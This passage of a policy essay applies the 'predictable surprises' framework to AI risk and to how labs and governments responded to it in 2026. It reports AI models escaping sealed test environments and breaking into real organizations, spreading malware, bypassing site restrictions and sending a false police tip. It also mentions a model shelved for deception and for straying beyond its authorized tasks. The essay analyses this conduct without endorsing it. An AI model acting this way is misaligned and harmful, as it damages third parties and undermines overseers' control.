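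Roy-Stang and Davies reviewed existing research and ran no experiments of their own. They argue that biases found in other settings apply to AI, and they propose experiments to check. Not all of these biases lead to complacency. They note that films and repeated headlines can make AI seem more dangerous than it is, and that people may mistake a few failures for a general pattern. They also point out that people underestimate the chance that at least one of many unlikely events will happen, which would lead them to underestimate the risk of losing control of AI if there are many ways it could happen. But people also overestimate the chance that several things will all happen together, and a sceptic could say that each route to loss of control requires several things to happen together. Without experiments on how people judge AI risk, we can't tell from these biases whether people worry too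 little or too much.

### Who gains from inaction

AI labs and their investors have an obvious interest in avoiding restrictions. Public Citizen accuses the companies behind the cyberattack letter of fighting to weaken or block safeguards. In Common Dreams' *Watchdog Denounces 'Staggering and Disgusting' Hypocrisy of AI Industry Giants*, it complains that the industry spent years trying to prevent regulation. These accusations come from an opponent, since Public Citizen is a plaintiff in the November lawsuit.

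Unlike the tobacco industry, which spread confusion about the hazard, the heads of several AI labs describe it in public and ask for a slowdown. Their critics think they benefit from doing so. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, believes Amodei's concern is genuine but says it "takes a back seat to his commercial ambitions". Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public when Amodei published his essay, and Karpf argues that all of the essay's proposals would favour the company. Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs' Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, writes in The Intercept that talk of extinction helps executives avoid questions about present harms, such as those from data centres and military AI.

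A warning from someone who may profit from it is weaker evidence than an admission against the speaker's own interests. But Lennard herself notes that AI stocks fell in the days around the executives' warnings, which companies would not want if the warnings were a sales pitch. The critics' argument is also stronger against Amodei's remedies than against his diagnosis. A lab leader could exaggerate the danger to win favourable rules, but that would not explain why hundreds of outside specialists are also worried.

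AI risk also doesn't fully fit the pattern in which only a minority gains from inaction. If Amodei is right about medicine, sick people gain from faster AI development too. They had no comparable interest in lax airport screening or in auditors who sold consulting.

### The case against the fit

In *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor deny that catastrophe is the likely outcome. They compare AI to electricity and the internet, which changed the world over decades. New methods have to become products, people have to adopt them, and organizations have to rearrange their work around them. Factories got little benefit from electric power until nearly 40 years after Edison's first central generating station, because owners first had to redesign them. Adoption is even slower where mistakes are dangerous.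 One hospital tool for predicting sepsis looked accurate in the developer's own tests, then missed two thirds of cases in use.

Narayanan and Kapoor think this argument would hold even if AI methods improved arbitrarily fast, because they expect both the benefits and the risks to come mainly from deployment. In their view, people would keep control and institutions would have time to adapt. They argue that drastic measures against superintelligent AI would make things much worse if AI turned out to be a normal technology, and they prefer to reduce uncertainty and build resilience.

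This is a serious objection to a general slowdown, because any harm a preventive measure does counts against it. It is a much weaker objection to resilience measures such as protecting hospitals and water systems from cyberattacks. The account of slow adoption also fits careful buyers better than attackers, who don't need a hospital's approval to use a new tool. In recent incidents, models attacked outside systems during testing, before any customer had adopted them.

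Narayanan and Kapoor say they are describing the median outcome and haven't tried to quantify probabilities. A city that floods once in fifty years has a dry median year, but it still needs a flood wall. Similarly, they can be right about what will probably happen even if there is a 2% chance of disaster that is worth paying to reduce.

A different difficulty is that forecasters have tended to underestimate AI. In October 2026 Todd scored 18 months of predictions in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. The general public and superforecasters, people with a strong record of prediction, did worst. They had expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annual revenue by the end of 2026, but the companies passed that figure by July. Todd was more bullish than most, but he had predicted that models would score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of difficult mathematics,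 by the end of the year. They reached 94% by September.

Even corrections are hard to get right. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, predicted that the longest time horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year. By March a new model had reached an estimated 12 hours, with a margin of error from 5 to 66 hours, and Cotra called her forecast much too conservative in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026). METR's November figure of 27 hours is close to her original forecast, though it comes from a harder set of tasks.

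Todd's results support the claim that the problem is getting worse, since capabilities grew faster than almost everyone expected. They also weaken the claim that leaders had the information they needed. If skilled forecasters couldn't tell what models would do eighteen months later, a minister who relied on them could hardly have known. Lab leaders have less of an excuse, because Todd found that they were only slightly too optimistic about progress and so had a better idea than most of what was coming. But they could foresee how capable a model would be without knowing how much harm it would do.

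On that question the experts disagree widely, especially about loss of control.

| Source | Outcome | Period | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irving | Everyone dies because of smarter-than-human AI | None given | About 50% |
| Amodei, quoted by Swenson | AI's future goes "really, really badly" | None given | 25% |
| Panel of Saeri and colleagues | Misalignment causes a catastrophe, such as 1 million deaths | To 2030 | About 17% |
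| Earlier forecasting tournaments, cited by Saeri and colleagues | AI causes 800 million deaths | To 2030 | 0.01–0.35% |

Some of the spread in estimates comes from the questions, because 800 million deaths is a much higher threshold than 1 million. But Saeri and colleagues found that the experts they surveyed also disagreed sharply about how likely catastrophe was when answering the same question. Misalignment was among the risks they disagreed about more, because there are no past cases from which to estimate a rate. Experts on loss of control are far from the kind of consensus Bazerman relied on when he called climate change a predictable surprise.

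Past cyberattacks provide a record to work from, and the companies themselves have warned that time to prepare is short. A catastrophic AI-enabled cyberattack could therefore reasonably be called a predictable surprise, at least if a government had neglected defences that were clearly worth their cost. The term fits bioterrorism less well because there are few past cases. If loss of control caused a catastrophe, leaders would have been warned, but some could fairly say that they had looked at the same evidence as Irving and judged the probability to be much lower.

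## What would the prescriptions require of AI labs and governments?

The table lists the tools Bazerman and Watkins recommend for each of the three tasks. The right-hand column extends their advice to AI. The match between tools and barriers is approximate.

| Task | Tool | Main barrier | What it could mean for AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognition | Better measurement | Nobody scans for the threat | Count how often models leave their test environments, including near misses |
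| Recognition | Intelligence networks | Several people each hold part of the information | Labs, outside testers and governments share incident reports |
| Recognition | Scenario planning | Positive illusions, lack of vividness | Before a test, work out what a model could do if its isolation failed |
| Recognition | Disciplined learning | The organization forgets, or learns too narrow a lesson | After fixing one kind of test, check all the others |
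| Prioritization | Structured dialogue | Egocentrism, warnings that stay within one team | Executives answer safety objections in writing before a release |
| Prioritization | Decision analysis | Overdiscounting the future, omission bias | Compare a safeguard's cost with the average loss it prevents |
| Prioritization | Changed incentives | Rewards for shipping on time | Let a safety team stop a release |
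| Mobilization | Persuasion | Status quo bias | Show officials a real incident |
| Mobilization | Coalitions | Lobbying by groups that gain from delay | Rival labs, or rival states, accept common rules |
| Mobilization | Structured problem-solving | Inertia after everyone agrees | Give each fix an owner, a deadline and a budget |

### When safety tests reached real systems

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that the models that attacked Hugging Face had first escaped from a sealed test environment. This prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 runs of its own cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported three cases in which Claude models had broken into real organizations. In September, Anthropic added a fourth in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*. Meta and Google confirmed similar cases,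 according to CNN and The Indian Express.

In all four Anthropic cases, the model's task was to break into a fictional target and retrieve a hidden piece of data. Anthropic told the models that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration in an outside partner's test environment gave them access. One model attacked a real company with the same name as its fictional target. Another published malicious software in a public repository, and 15 outside systems installed it.

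The first three incidents involved six runs, or about 1 in 23,500 of those Anthropic reviewed. In a single run, the danger would have seemed negligible. But at that rate, a lab doing 10,000 runs has about a 35% chance of at least one break-in. The true figure is somewhat lower, because four of the six runs were of the same exercise. Suppose, for illustration, that checking the isolation before those 10,000 runs costs $10,000 and that a break-in costs $1 million. The check is then worth doing if it would prevent a break-in with more than a 1% chance of happening. Anthropic's leaders did not know the rate beforehand, but a rough guess would have been enough to justify the check.

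Anthropic had already described milder forms of the two faults it later found in the models: recklessness in pursuing a task and a tendency to interpret evidence in whatever way justified carrying on. But neither Anthropic nor its partner knew that the internet connection was open. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) acknowledges that the company had relied largely on one layer of defence, the configuration of the environment. A company-wide security drive that began in April had overlooked evaluations, especially those run by third parties.

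According to The New York Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026), two OpenAI employees emailed top executives months before the escape, worried that nobody was properly monitoring the newest models during tests. The executives replied that testing had to move quickly for the models to come out on time. The employees said the company added no safeguards. Reuters' *OpenAI Employees Warned About Operational Security Lapses For Years* (2026) reports that internal complaints about security began before ChatGPT launched in late 2022.

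So Anthropic failed mainly at recognition and OpenAI mainly at prioritization. Anthropic's case still counts as a predictable surprise under the broader definition, because its leaders could have learned of the open connection by having someone check. The verdict on OpenAI needs more caution, because reporters looked for warnings after the break-in, and we don't know how many similar complaints were not followed by an incident. The employees also warned about poor monitoring, whereas the models escaped through a software flaw that nobody had known about. But better monitoring might have caught the escape whatever its route, and it would have been a small burden compared with what followed.

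### Did Anthropic learn?

Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity tests on 23 July, the day it found signs of a problem. By the end of August it had built a monitor that blocks escape attempts as they happen, and had asked its partners to keep tests offline by default and to verify the isolation before each one.

Those rules covered cybersecurity tests. In October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described a wider set of cases, in which Claude had submitted a sensitive form on a real website or bypassed a restriction to reach data that required a fee. Some of the sites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal. Southern's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (2026) reports that Anthropic has now cut off live web access for all its internal evaluations.

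The suspension shows that Anthropic learned, because it extended the lesson from one kind of test to all of them. But the suspension came more than two months after the first discovery, and a disciplined review in July would have listed every other test with a live connection. In Anthropic's defence, by September it had searched about 481 million transcripts, including many from other kinds of test, and found nothing else as severe as the four break-ins.

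Anthropic's change of diagnosis is better evidence of learning. In July it called the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because the models had written that they thought everything around them was simulated. In September it withdrew that judgment and said it should not have relied so heavily on the models' own statements. When its researchers recreated part of the worst incident, the model responsible, Claude Mythos 5, took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models did so about 30% of the time. Cutting off internet access during evaluations removes the opportunity for such actions there, but the models' tendency to take them remains. Some of the October cases also came from Anthropic's internal use of Claude, which the suspension does not cover.

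The UK AI Security Institute, a government tester, made a similar mistake. It deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access, which was its standard practice at the time, and the model took unauthorized actions affecting real people and organizations in 9 of 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The institute has since ended the practice. An intelligence network linking the labs and the institute might have led one of them to question the practice earlier, since they were all testing similar models in similar ways.

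### How a hazard becomes routine

*The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Graham and colleagues, 2026) describes a barrier that Bazerman and Watkins's list does not quite cover. The sociologist Diane Vaughan coined the term "normalization of deviance" for what happened at NASA before the space shuttle *Challenger* broke apart in 1986. Engineers had documented damage to the seals on the booster rockets. Each flight that came back safely made the damage seem more acceptable, until the people urging delay had to prove that a launch was unsafe. Leaders in this position once recognized the hazard but no longer consider it one, so repeating the warning achieves little.

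Barkett and colleagues identify four causes: pressure to produce, false assurance from past success, an organizational structure that keeps information from the people who could act on it, and outside oversight that loses its independence. The executives' reply to the two OpenAI employees is a clear example of pressure to produce. A less clear example comes from Anthropic, where human reviewers sometimes dismissed automated warnings about flawed training environments as false alarms, so the flaws stayed in training for longer. Some warnings are false alarms, though, and Anthropic has also acted against the pressure to produce. In April it froze changes to its training environments for about a month, and it moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy.

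Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026), in *Unsafe at any AUC*, reach similar conclusions from disasters such as Chernobyl, Bhopal and the Therac-25, a radiation machine that killed patients in the 1980s. They blame cultures of "no bad news" and constant rush, and recommend senior safety posts and rewards for people who habitually find fault. Barkett and colleagues want safety teams to be able to halt a release without being overruled by managers under pressure to ship, and want managers to answer every safety objection in writing. These are versions of changed incentives and structured dialogue. OpenAI's executives would have found it harder to dismiss the emails if they had needed to write down why the risk was acceptable.

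Both papers argue from case studies of organizations that failed. Barkett and colleagues say their cases show how the four mechanisms operate, not how often they end in disaster. Many organizations rush without having a disaster. Kroll and colleagues reject talk of "existential risk" from hypothetical future AI, so their work supports better management of today's systems but not forecasts of loss of control.

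### Who chooses the evaluator?

Bazerman's argument that even honest auditors lean towards their clients applies more strongly to AI evaluators, because AI evaluation lacks the settled rules that accounting has. Anthropic interpreted the same transcripts as an operational failure in July and as misalignment in September. An evaluator who wanted the company's business could have accepted the first interpretation in good faith and looked no further.

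METR, which is investigating the four incidents, has unusually good access. In *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access*, Abdullahi (2026) reports that METR's researchers can use Anthropic's internal systems as employees do, and that Anthropic allows its staff to share confidential information with them. But Anthropic chose METR, and the first agreement ran for eight weeks and could be extended only if both sides agreed. Even an evaluator who takes no fee has a reason to stay on good terms with a lab that can decline to renew. There is no evidence that this has softened METR's findings, but Bazerman's point is that the evaluators might not notice if it did.

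As with auditors, the remedy is to remove the conflict of interest. A regulator or a pooled fund could choose and pay the evaluator for a fixed term, and the law could give the evaluator a right of access that the lab couldn't withdraw. Barkett and colleagues propose a similar arrangement, modelled on the US National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates air crashes independently of both the airlines and the aviation regulator and publishes its findings in full. They contrast it with the certification of the Boeing 737 MAX, in which Boeing employees did much of the safety analysis on the regulator's behalf. The UK institute's mistake shows that independence doesn't guarantee competence. A public evaluator also needs people who understand the latest models, and most of those people work at the labs.

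### What the states require

Three American states have turned some of these tools into law. The Paypers, in *New York RAISE Act* (2026), sets out the first two:

- California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks, protects whistleblowers and sets a 15-day deadline for reporting incidents.
- New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. They must publish frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation.
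- Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027. From 2028 it will require annual independent audits of large developers, the first state law to do so, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

Incident reports help with recognition, and New York's shorter deadline is more useful than California's if other labs are exposed to the same fault. Anthropic identified its first three incidents on 24 July and published them on 30 July, which would be well within California's limit but outside New York's. Neither deadline helps if the lab hasn't noticed the incident. Fortune and The Business Times reported that in July a Claude model sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders, and that the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

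California's protection for whistleblowers bears most directly on what happened at OpenAI, where employees had a warning to give while executives were trying to meet a release date. The protection makes it safer for employees to speak up, but it can't make executives listen. New York's $1 million fine adds little pressure, because it is at most 0.2% of a year's revenue for even the smallest developer covered.

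The Illinois audits could do more than either of the other laws, but US law required audits of Enron too. If the developer chooses and pays its auditor, and can switch to a more lenient one the next year, Illinois will have recreated the arrangement that Bazerman criticized in 1997.

### Signs of mobilization

The best evidence that a lab has mobilized is that it gives something up. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model planned for release in October, after it fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). The Wall Street Journal had reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within its authorized tasks. OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in mid-November, so the sacrifice was modest. Still, the company put a safety result ahead of a release date,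 which is the opposite of what its executives had told the two employees.

Dario Amodei disclosed on 30 November that Anthropic had delayed the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that the company wanted time to improve its alignment training and to secure the model's weights, the files needed to copy it. No incident had forced the decision. Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making later models more capable.

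Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American labs are rarely more than a few months apart. METR's latest estimate is that time horizons double every 3.6 months, which means they grow by about 30% in six weeks and about 9% in 14 days. A delay of weeks is useful for finishing a specific piece of security work, but it is far shorter than the extra year or two that Amodei wanted in September.

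*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes legislation with five parts: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators embedded in the labs, speed limits on AI that improves itself without human guidance, and a slower pace at the frontier generally. Amodei wants any federal law to set a minimum that states may exceed. These proposals are closer to structured problem-solving than his September warning was, because a legislator could draft a bill from them.

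The US administration prefers voluntary measures. On 29 September President Trump and the heads of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, Trump's preferred name for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists four layers of control the companies should set up: monitoring of their models, an internal team to check the monitoring, an outside auditor and an independent committee of the board. The accord creates no legal duties, though Trump called it "morally binding". *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes it as formalizing industry self-regulation. In August the administration also finished a voluntary framework for evaluating advanced models, but it would not say what the framework contained or who had seen it, according to *White House finalizes AI framework behind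 closed doors* (Axios, 2026).

The accord is better designed than you would expect of a voluntary agreement. A board committee that hears directly from auditors could have received the OpenAI employees' warning without relying on the executives who wanted to ship to pass it on. But the companies set up the controls themselves and can legally drop them.

Britain's proposal is broader. Andy Burnham, the prime minister, wants to use the country's 2027 presidency of the G20 to agree a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use, according to his office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). Business Quarter reports that he wants international principles to come before a dedicated British AI bill. That order makes sense if a national law would only push development elsewhere. But it also lets the government put off a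 law it could pass now, and so far the compact has committed nobody to spend or give up anything.

### Can one lab or country achieve anything alone?

Bazerman and Watkins mostly advise a single leader who wants to protect one organization, but AI labs compete with one another, and so do states. A lab that slows down may just let a less careful rival take the lead.

Suppose five labs each have an independent 2% chance of causing a catastrophe. The total risk is about 9.6%. If one lab halves its own risk, the total falls to 8.7%, and if all five do, it falls to 4.9%. One lab acting alone therefore achieves about a fifth of the reduction that all five could achieve together. But if the other four speed up to take advantage of its restraint, and the risk at each rises to 2.3%, the total becomes 9.8%, slightly higher than if no lab had shown restraint.

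This objection is strong against a lab slowing down alone, but much weaker against the recognition tools. A lab that seals its test environments or listens to its staff loses little ground to its rivals, and it avoids breaking into other people's computers whatever its rivals do.

When a measure does make a lab lose its lead, *Predictable Surprises* recommends building a coalition. Amodei thinks competition can help build one. He says that when recruits join Anthropic because of a safety practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and that those companies then become much more interested in the practice. The only evidence is his own account, and Anthropic benefits commercially from it. The approach also works only for practices that recruits can see and that set a lab back less than losing those recruits would. A long delay in training would probably set it back more.

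A coalition for slowing down needs members who can check on one another. Anthropic has asked for a "lawful, verifiable, effective mechanism". Competition law restricts agreements between rivals to hold back products, so the labs would probably need a government to authorize or impose a lawful arrangement. Each lab would also want proof that the others were complying, so independent evaluators would need to verify compliance in addition to their other work. A federal law like the one Amodei proposes would meet both needs for American companies, and a lab that obeyed it would no longer fall behind domestic rivals as a result.

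It would not bind Chinese labs. Trump has rejected calls to work with China on AI safety, according to The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026), though Amodei notes that the White House has taken steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting incidents. A hotline is a small intelligence network. It is easier to agree on than a limit on training because it requires neither country to slow down, and either side could use it to warn the other of a fault that both had overlooked. The United States and China are both in the G20, so Burnham could begin with disclosing incidents and leave the harder argument over pace until the two governments have some experience exchanging reports.
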